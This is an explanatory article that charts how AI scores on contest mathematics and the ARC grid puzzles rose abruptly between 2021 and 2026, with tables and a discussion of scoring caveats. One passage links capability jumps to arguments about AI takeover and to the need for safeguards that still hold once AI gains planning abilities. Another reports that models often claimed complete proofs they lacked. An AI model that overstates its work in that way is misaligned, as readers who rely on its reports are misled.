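# How AI's weak spots in competition mathematics and ARC reasoning puzzles closed abruptly, and what that implies for other weak spots

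## Background on reasoning models, contest mathematics and ARC puzzles

For years language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, did badly at olympiad-style contest mathematics and at the small coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Starting in September 2024, a new kind of model closed most of both gaps within months, and models have since closed most of the gap on the harder tests written as replacements. By November 2026 the top entries in *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the puzzles, were above 95% on all three generations of ARC. This history matters because people plan around what AI does badly and want to know how long such weaknesses last.

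### From base models to reasoning models

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting neural network is called a base model. Given a mathematics problem, it writes a plausible continuation, which may not include a correct solution. Most developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and until late 2024 the best public systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, were instruction-following models of this kind. A reasoning model gets another round of training, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which attempts that end in a right answer make similar attempts more likely. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, which is intermediate text that works towards the answer. OpenAI announced the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024),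 the training taught o1 to split hard steps into easier ones, correct its own mistakes and switch approach when one was failing.

A model produces text piece by piece, and each piece takes another pass through the network, so a chain of thought of twenty thousand words uses something like a thousand times the computation of a twenty-word reply. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used in training. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest against both kinds and found that it rose smoothly with each. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

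Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change the score considerably. The usual score, pass@1, is the average over the set when the model gets one attempt per problem. Under majority voting, the model makes many attempts and its most common final answer is scored. On the 2024 papers of one American school contest, o1 scored 74% at pass@1, 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick among 1,000 attempts. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right in 30% of its attempts, voting will nearly always produce the right answer when the errors are scattered over dozens of different numbers, but will usually produce the wrong one when 40% of its attempts contain the same mistake.

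Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, pass@64 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. Pass@k is useful for measuring what a model can produce at all, but it is a poor measure of what a user would get, because someone would still have to pick out a correct attempt from the *k*.

### The contests

Most of the mathematics scores come from competitions for school students. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is for students who did well in an earlier round. The current rules of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) admit at least the top 5% of entrants in one version of that round and the top 2.5% in the other. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The score is the number of right answers, with no partial credit and no penalty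 for wrong ones, as MAA (2008) set out for that year's exam. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so guessing is very unlikely to produce a good score. But a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number earns the same point as a sound one.

The strongest students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof-based exam with six problems, taken over two days for a total of nine hours and marked out of 42. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the same format, with seven points for each problem. Art of Problem Solving's *International Mathematical Olympiad* explains that full marks require a complete written proof. According to the IMO, only a few of the more than 600 contestants score 42 in a given year, and sometimes only one or none.

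AIME papers are much easier to use for testing or training an AI system than proofs written in ordinary prose. A few lines of code can mark an AIME paper, but a competent reader has to check a proof for gaps, which is slow and costly. A model can therefore do well on AIME before anyone knows how well it writes proofs.

### Chollet's argument and the first ARC test

The ARC puzzles came out of François Chollet's criticism of how AI researchers measured progress. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a program would need planning, learning and most of the rest of human thought to beat the best human chess players, because human players use all of these. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves. Chollet, then at Google, pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that neither the program nor the knowledge that went into it carried over to anything except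 similar board games. He concluded more generally that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if the developers know the task in advance. They can write their own understanding into the program, or supply so much training data that every situation it will meet is close to one it has already stored. With unlimited data, Chollet argued, something not much more sophisticated than a lookup table could master any video game.

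Chollet proposed to measure the efficiency of learning instead. On this definition a system's intelligence is the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given three things: what it had built in at the start (its priors), how much practice it got (its experience), and how far the test situations differ from the practice ones (the generalisation difficulty). Without its weighting terms, the formula averages this quantity over the tasks in the range:

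generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet defined each term through the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. No general method can compute such lengths exactly, so the formula guides the design of tests but does not by itself yield a score. The intuition is that if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

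ARC was Chollet's attempt at a test in this spirit. Each task shows a few pairs of grids (3.3 on average), with up to ten colours and at most 30 cells on a side. A single hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the whole output grid, including working out its size. The invented example below is much smaller than most real ones. Digits stand for colours, and dots are the empty background.

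```
             Input        Output

Example 1    2 2 . .      5 5 . .
             2 . . .      5 . . .
             . . . 5      . . . .
             . . . .      . . . .

Example 2    4 . . .      . . . .
             . . . .      . . . .
             . . 7 .      . . 4 .
             . 7 7 .      . 4 4 .

Test         . . . 6      ?
             . . . 6
             1 1 . .
             1 1 . .
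```

Several rules fit the first example. The upper shape might take the colour of the lower one, or colour 2 might always turn into 5. The second example rules out the first idea, because the upper shape vanishes there. A list of colour changes (2 becomes 5, 7 becomes 4, delete the rest) still fits both examples, but it has no entry for colours 6 and 1, so it gives no answer to the test. A rule based on size does give an answer. The larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, and the smaller one disappears. The answer is a grid with a two-by-two block of 6s in the bottom left corner and empty cells everywhere else. Chollet allowed three tries, but an answer with even one wrong cell counts as a failure.

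Solving this puzzle takes no schooling, only the habit of seeing touching cells as one object and some sense of more and less. Chollet restricted ARC to abilities like these, which developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge and which cover objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. That leaves out language and facts, which language models absorb in bulk. The design also discourages memorisation in other ways. Every task has its own rule, so a stored solution to one doesn't help with the next, and each task gives only a handful of examples, too few for a statistical learner to start from. Part of the test set is also private, because Chollet wanted the tasks to be new to the developers as well as to their systems. An engineer who has seen a puzzle can solve it and write the solution down as code, so the system's success would reflect the engineer's intelligence. In 2019 Chollet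 knew of no machine-learning technique, including deep learning, that could make a meaningful start on the test.

Two later papers question Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet's 2019 paper had already conceded much of this. It calls its claims about what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative", and lists among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had shown its scores to predict anything outside the test.

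### The second and third ARC tests

The foundation now calls the original benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), keeps the grids but combines rules within a task. In one task, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of matching shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one. The team paid 407 people to try candidate tasks in supervised sessions and kept only those that at least two people had solved.

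ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can act with a few keys and a click, but gets no instructions and is never told what counts as winning. Scores depend on how few actions the player uses as well as on success. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions, up to a cap (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 100 gets 1% for that level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%.

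### When a gap counts as closed

Here, a weak spot is a kind of task on which the best AI systems score well below a stated human reference level. The level needs stating because it depends on how human performance is measured. The foundation describes ARC-AGI-2 as fully solvable by humans, in the sense that at least two people solved each task, but Chollet and colleagues also report that, averaged by task, only 75% of human attempts succeeded. A system scoring 80% would be ahead of the typical tester but behind the testers taken together.

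Closure means that the best system reaches the stated human level on test items it has not seen before. This definition relies on scores, which can mislead. For ARC-AGI-1, *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases.

A weak spot closes abruptly if most of the gap to the human level disappears within about a year, after several years of slow progress. ARC-AGI-1 fits this definition. Developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores stayed near 34%. By the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 had reached between 76% and 88%, depending on how much compute it used. ARC-AGI-3 fits only partly. The best model scored 0.5% at launch, and six months later GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that controls what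 a model sees and remembers from one turn to the next. That progress was very fast, but the test was too new to have had years of slow progress first, so it is evidence of speed but not of a jump after long stagnation.

### The inference from these gaps to others

People draw a lesson from this history that one can set out in four steps:

1. The gaps in contest mathematics and ARC puzzles looked lasting.
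2. Both closed fast.
3. Other present weak spots resemble them.
4. So other present weak spots may close fast too.

Two good examples strongly support the "may" if it means only that a low score today is weak evidence of a low score next year. They fall well short of showing that any given weak spot will probably close within a year or two, because they don't show how many other gaps stayed open in the meantime.

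The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to check, since any two tasks resemble each other in some respect. Contest questions and grid puzzles are short and self-contained, and a program can mark them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that these similarities matter because reasoning models can automate a field where the underlying model already has enough knowledge and something gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. On that view, deciding which research question deserves a year's work is a very different sort of weak spot from AIME. GPT-6 Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 fits the point about feedback, since the games have exact win conditions, but it fits the point about knowledge less well, because the designers tried to make every game new and to exclude anything that required outside knowledge.

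The inference bears directly on one kind of argument about AI risk. People who doubt that AI systems could soon take power from humans often point to an ability that a takeover would require and that present systems lack, such as carrying out a plan over months or coping with surroundings that nobody prepared them for. That argument holds as long as the ability is both necessary and missing. If abilities can go from nearly absent to human level within a year, someone has to check about once a year that the ability is still missing, and anyone who relies on its absence needs safeguards that will still work once AI systems have it. ARC-AGI-3, which tests exploration, goal-finding and planning in unfamiliar settings, is a small example. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people to solve a new game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*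 reports that, in the more favourable harness, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation adds that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the governments and companies that a hostile AI system would have to get past.

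## Competition mathematics scores from 2021 to 2026

In March 2021, the best language model tested on a new set of school-contest problems got 7% of them right. By July 2026, at least two models had scored full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The table lists the main scores from this period with their test conditions, because scores from a single attempt, a vote over 64 attempts and three days of computing are not directly comparable. Each date is when the contest was held or the system was released.

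| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mar 2021 | GPT-2 | 6.9% | One attempt | Program |
| MATH | Jun 2022 | Minerva | 33.6%; 50.3% | One attempt; vote of 64 | Program |
| MATH | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 60.3% | One attempt | Program |
| MATH | Sep 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | One attempt | Program |
| AIME 2024 | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3%; 13.4% | One attempt; vote of 64 | Program |
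| AIME 2024 | Sep 2024 | o1 | 74.4%; 83.3% | One attempt; vote of 64 | Program |
| AIME 2025 | Aug 2025 | Best public models | Over 95% on questions 1–13, 69% on 14–15 | Average of four attempts | Program |
| IMO 2024 | Jul 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28/42 | Formal languages, two to three days | Company's own report |
| USAMO 2025 | Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3/42 | Average of four attempts | Academic team's judges |
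| IMO 2025 | Jul 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35/42 | Students' time limit | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | Jul 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 35/42 | Students' time limit | Former medallists |
| IMO 2026 | Jul 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 42/42 | Not stated | Not stated |
| IMO 2026 | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42/42 | No internet | Other AI models |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | Best models | Under 2% | 300 problems | Program |
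| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | Best model | About 5% | First version, 50 problems | Program |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected version, 43 problems | Program |

### MATH and Minerva

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with short final answers that a program can check. The problems are sorted into five levels of difficulty, with AIME questions at the top. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, had the best score, 6.9%. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times bigger but lacked the extra mathematics training given to GPT-2, scored 5.2%. Having a model write out its steps before answering lowered its score. For comparison, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems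 without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time IMO gold medallist solved 18.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that bigger models would fix this. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters had raised GPT-2's score by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, or a model with around 10³⁵ parameters. They called that impractical and concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms.

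Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, passed 40%, but only by majority vote. It scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% when its most common answer across 64 attempts was counted. Google made Minerva by further training PaLM, an existing general model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*).

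The 2021 extrapolation was right about the effect of model size. For a model the size of PaLM, it predicts a score of about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8% before the extra training. The extrapolation failed to predict later scores because developers also changed other things, chiefly the training text, and those changes added 25 points without increasing model size.

In May 2024 GPT-4o scored 60.3% on MATH in one attempt, and o1 reached 94.8% that September. Scores had already risen by more than 50 points in three years before anyone released a reasoning model, so MATH had not been through a long stagnation. The phrase "years of slow progress" fits AIME and the proof contests much better.

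### AIME

OpenAI's o1 announcement gives GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME papers as 12%, while its appendix lists 9.3% for a single attempt and 13.4% for a vote, which takes the most common answer from 64 attempts. All three scores amount to about one or two questions out of fifteen. Voting barely helped GPT-4o, presumably because the right answer was seldom the most common one. The early version of o1, o1-preview, scored 44.6% on a single attempt and gained 12 points from voting. The full o1 scored 74.4% on a single attempt and gained 9.

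With 1,000 attempts per question, o1 scored 93%, which would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States and above the USAMO cutoff, but students get only one attempt.

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. By then, systems such as o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had brought the 2024 and 2025 AIME close to saturation, as Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues noted in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted the 2025 contest problems by difficulty and found that the best public models scored above 95% on AIME questions 1 to 13. On the last two questions of each exam, which are the hardest, the top score was GPT-5's 69%. A model that scored 95% on the first 13 questions and 69% on the last two would get about 92% overall.

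GPT-5 solved each of those last questions at least once in four tries, so Epoch attributed the shortfall to unreliability rather than inability. Four questions are thin evidence, but GPT-5 did much the same on the harder half of a student-run contest, where it scored 78% and solved 14 of the 15 problems at least once.

Epoch took most of these scores from MathArena, which tests models on new contests as they come out, so the models are less likely to have seen the questions before. The project's paper, *MathArena* (2025), reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

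### Written proofs

In proof contests, the first strong result came before o1. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (July 2024) presented two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of that year's six IMO problems for 28 points, one short of a gold medal, as McKay reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad*. They worked in formal languages, which let a program check each step, and they took two to three days, while students get four and a half hours per session, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. The result did not show whether a general language model could write a proof that a human marker would accept.

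In March 2025, reasoning models mostly could not write correct full solutions to new USAMO problems. Petrov and colleagues began testing models on that year's six problems within hours of the problems' release. They eventually tested eleven models and had each one write four full solutions to every problem. Their four judges had all been on a national IMO team or in the final selection for one. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven points. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote its own from solutions it had found on the Art of Problem Solving forums and checked.

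Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model available before the problems became public that scored above 5%, with 10.3 points out of 42 (about 25%). Three later models also passed 5%, namely an updated DeepSeek-R1 (12.6 points), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0). The other seven scored between 0.9 and 2.0 points, and the judges found only one perfect solution among their 168. The four higher-scoring models were among those the team added after the first round of marking, when the judges could no longer be fully blind to which model they were reading. This may have shifted some scores slightly, but it could hardly account for the difference between 2 points and 10.

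For each failed solution the judges recorded the first error. Faulty logic was the most common kind, and models often waved a decisive step through as "trivial". Others assumed something they had not proved, or tried the same hopeless approach in all four attempts. Most calculated well. What set them apart from students was confidence, since people usually know when they have not solved a problem, whereas the models almost always announced a complete proof. (o3 twice admitted that it had none.)

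Some of the errors seem to come from training on questions with one final answer. Models drew a box around an "answer" on problems that required only a proof. Alibaba's QwQ model correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in problem 5, then boxed the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, which can produce the right number on AIME but does not prove the general claim.

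Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". Four months later two companies had gold-level scores on the 2025 IMO. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's score of 35 points, and OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. Both systems solved five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical prose and within the students' time limit.

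Google DeepMind's score has stronger backing than OpenAI's. The IMO's own coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they use for students, as IT-Online reported, and the IMO president confirmed the 35 points (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*. Even the official marking was partly informal. A contributor to the forum discussion *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* pointed out that there were no agreed rules for AI entries, whereas a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero. A company that did badly could presumably have withheld its score.

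Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that this leap was smaller than it looked, because models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many of the USAMO problems in March and lacked only minor improvements. The difficulty of the IMO problems partly supports this. Both systems solved the five problems that Epoch rated 7 or 8, on a scale where the hardest olympiad problems rate 9, and neither solved the one rated 9. Epoch also tried the public version of Deep Think ten times on each of two hard problems from the 2024 IMO, and it failed every time. Still, o3-mini had scored only 0.9 points out of 42 in March, so if it already had the ability, users had no way to make use of it then.

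AI models solved the last problem within a year. In *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but did not say who marked it. The coding-tool company Cline gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same score. Few people do as well. In the IMO's published results, two of the six US team members had perfect scores, and a teammate with 39 points ranked ninth in the world.

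In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, AI models marked the proofs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 scored each proof without being told which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Petrov and colleagues tried AI marking in 2025 and found that the AI markers gave up to 22 times as many points as human judges, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. The 2026 markers are much stronger models, and other groups have reproduced GPT-5.6 Sol's full marks, so the score is probably sound.

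### FrontierMath

By late 2024 the older answer-only tests were too easy to separate the leading models, so that November Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), recounts the benchmark's history. Tier 1 is about as hard as an olympiad or a difficult undergraduate course, and Tier 3 is like the exploratory problems of an early doctorate. Leading models initially solved under 2% of the set. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, for which professors and postdocs each spent weeks of research on one question with a checkable answer. The best model scored about 5% on this tier.

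A model taking FrontierMath Tier 4 can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It submits a short program that outputs its answer (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it. GPT-5 Pro had solved 13% of Tier 4 that autumn (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and Gemini 3 Pro then solved 19%. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems, or 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

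In June 2026, an audit by Epoch led to a corrected version of the test. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, had noticed more errors than expected. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of all FrontierMath problems had errors. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. On the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and, in September, GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 private problems.

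Some of that rise must come from the repairs, since a model cannot match a wrong answer key. But the repairs cannot explain all of it. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, it would have solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%, which is still more than 35 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated once every problem had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. A correct answer does not always mean that a model did the intended mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

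AI models have not saturated research mathematics as they have competition mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and a computer to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The company's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, and 63% of those results were full solutions.

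### Points gained per month

Dividing each gain by the months it took gives a rough measure of pace. GPT-4o, from May 2024, counts here as the last model before the change, and o1 as the first after it.

| Test | Period | Change in best score | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mar 2021 – May 2024 | 6.9% to 60.3% | 1.4 |
| MATH | May – Sep 2024 | 60.3% to 94.8% | 8.6 |
| AIME | Mar 2021 – May 2024 | From 0% or more to 9.3% | At most 0.2 |
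| AIME | May – Sep 2024 | 9.3% to 74.4% | 16 |
| AIME | Sep 2024 – Aug 2025 | 74.4% to about 92% | 1.6 |
| Olympiad proofs | Mar – Jul 2025 | 25% to 83% | 15 |
| Olympiad proofs | Jul 2025 – Jul 2026 | 83% to 100% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 – Sep 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 6.6 |

The first AIME figure is an upper bound, because the best model of 2021 could not have scored below zero, so the gain up to GPT-4o cannot exceed 9.3 points. The figures for May to September 2024 somewhat overstate the pace of progress, because they count the results of a long development effort as gains made between two launches. Even over the fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, AIME scores rose by 5.5 points a month, more than twenty times the maximum rate for the earlier period. On MATH the pace rose about sixfold, from a much higher starting rate. The later AIME and olympiad figures are low mostly because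 few points were left to gain.

General models made their big jump on proofs between the 2025 USAMO and the IMO that July, not in September 2024. On the USAMO, o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, scored 1.2 points out of 42.

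## ARC puzzle scores from 2019 to 2026

ARC scores stayed low for years and then jumped in late 2024, much as AIME scores did. ARC Prize then replaced the test twice, and AI systems beat each new version faster than the one before.

An ARC score means little without knowing which test set it comes from. Anyone can download the public tasks. The private tasks are used in a yearly contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. ARC Prize requires every entry to run without internet access, which excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude. To test those models, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the companies that run them. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that the organisers did not want to hand over the private set, so they made a separate "semi-private" set. On the first two ARC tests, a system gets two attempts per task.

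### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks by searching for a short program that turned each example input into its output. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and four years later GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set. These scores are low even compared with brute-force search without AI, which can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), though it has to try over 100 million programs per task.

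The first reasoning models raised scores much less on ARC than on AIME. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary instruction-following model. o1-preview took 70 hours to complete the 400 public tasks, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes. The full o1 scored about 32% on ARC, according to the blog post *Merry Christmas from OpenAI*, and 74% on AIME. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, scored higher than all of these models on ARC, with 53.5% on the private set at a cost of about $0.25 per task.

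On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced the scores of o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's next model. ARC Prize ran it at two levels of compute, with the model making either 6 or 1,024 separate attempts (samples) at reasoning through each task.

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
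| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

The larger setting used about 172 times as much compute and added 11.8 points on the semi-private set, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase.

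The dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this model. ARC Prize has revised them twice, most recently using a price of $80 per million tokens. The $167 figure seems not to have been updated, since it fits an earlier price of about $600 per million and would be about $22 at the current one. The price change also explains why some ARC Prize pages list the smaller semi-private run at $200 per task. People cost about $5 per task, less than the model on any of these estimates.

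Whether o3-preview matched human performance depends on which people it is compared with. With six samples, it beat the 64% average that 1,729 online workers scored on the public evaluation tasks in a separate study. But two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview scored about ten points lower than either of them. It also failed about 9% of the public tasks, or about 34 puzzles, which ARC Prize considered straightforward for people.

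Few people ever had access to that performance. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from o3-preview, with less test-time compute available and extra tuning for chat. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on three quarters of the public ARC training tasks, and said it had not trained the released model on ARC directly. The o3 that customers could use, released four months after the 87.5% result, scored about the same as the 2024 contest winner, though the two were tested on different hidden sets.

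Chollet nevertheless thought o3-preview was different in kind from earlier language models. In the December report, Chollet described those models as stores of small programs. A prompt retrieves the program that fits best, and the model applies it. A larger store covers more situations but helps little with a puzzle whose rule is new. Chollet thought o3 instead searched through many possible chains of thought, each describing in plain language how to solve the puzzle, with some evaluator model guiding the search. That would let o3 combine familiar steps into a new solution, which Chollet considered "a genuine breakthrough". Chollet also thought no amount of extra compute would have let GPT-4 match o3's results.

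Chollet acknowledged at the time that this account of the mechanism was a guess, since OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. He also saw two weaknesses in the supposed method. Its recipes were in words, so they could not be run and checked like computer code, and the system seemed to depend on chains of thought that human experts had labelled.

The scores support one of Chollet's claims, that years of scaling up base models had done little for ARC and a reasoning model then raised scores a great deal. They give less support to the idea that o3's way of searching was essential. By the same month, a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs could score 81% on the private set, and none of those programs could have used o3. ARC Prize had also judged o1 quite differently three months earlier. It thought o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and would still struggle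 wherever a task needed new reasoning on the spot. As far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell, o3 used more of the same approach as o1.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize launched the second test on 24 March 2025, after removing every task that the 2020 contest programs had solved by brute force and designing new ones around the observed failures of reasoning models. In some tasks a shape stands for something else, and in others the rule that applies depends on the context.

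AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. The launch post (ARC Prize, 2025) listed no AI system above 4%, and GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, scored zero. The foundation estimated that o3-preview might score 15% to 20%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per task.

| Date | System | Score | Test set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 3% | Private | $0.25 |
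| Mar 2025 | o3-preview, 6 samples | About 4%, estimated | Semi-private | $200 at the older price |
| Apr 2025 | o3, medium setting | 2.9% | Semi-private | $2.52 |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, 2025 contest winner | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | Semi-private | $1.90 |
| Dec 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private | $31 |
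| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private | $13.62 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | Semi-private | $1.87 |
| Dec 2026 | Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | 91.25% | Private | Not given |

Most of the gain came in less than six months. In November 2025, the best contest program solved less than a quarter of the private tasks. By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called the first two tests effectively saturated. High scores then quickly became cheaper. GPT-5.5 matched Deep Think at about a seventh of the cost, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

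That is also less than people cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $17 per task, mostly in attendance fees, and thought $2 to $5 might be possible.

ARC Prize's leaderboard gives humans 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but nobody is known to have solved the whole set. The 100% means that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task solved at least part of it. At launch, ARC Prize put the average tester's score at 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 53% or less for the semi-private set, where an average of about 4.8 people solved each task. Chollet and colleagues report 75%, which seems to be higher because it includes the easier public training tasks.

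The post also questions how the team chose the tasks. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is still about a 26% chance that two or more succeed, so some very hard puzzles probably got in. The testers also had 90 minutes and a $5 reward per solution, so it made sense to skip difficult puzzles. Both points suggest that 53% understates what a patient person could do.

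Some tasks were also suspected of having several equally good answers, which would keep any solver from getting close to 100%. The author predicted that no system would ever pass 95%. The best entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard have since passed that score, so few tasks can come down to luck, although the second attempt helps when a puzzle has two plausible answers.

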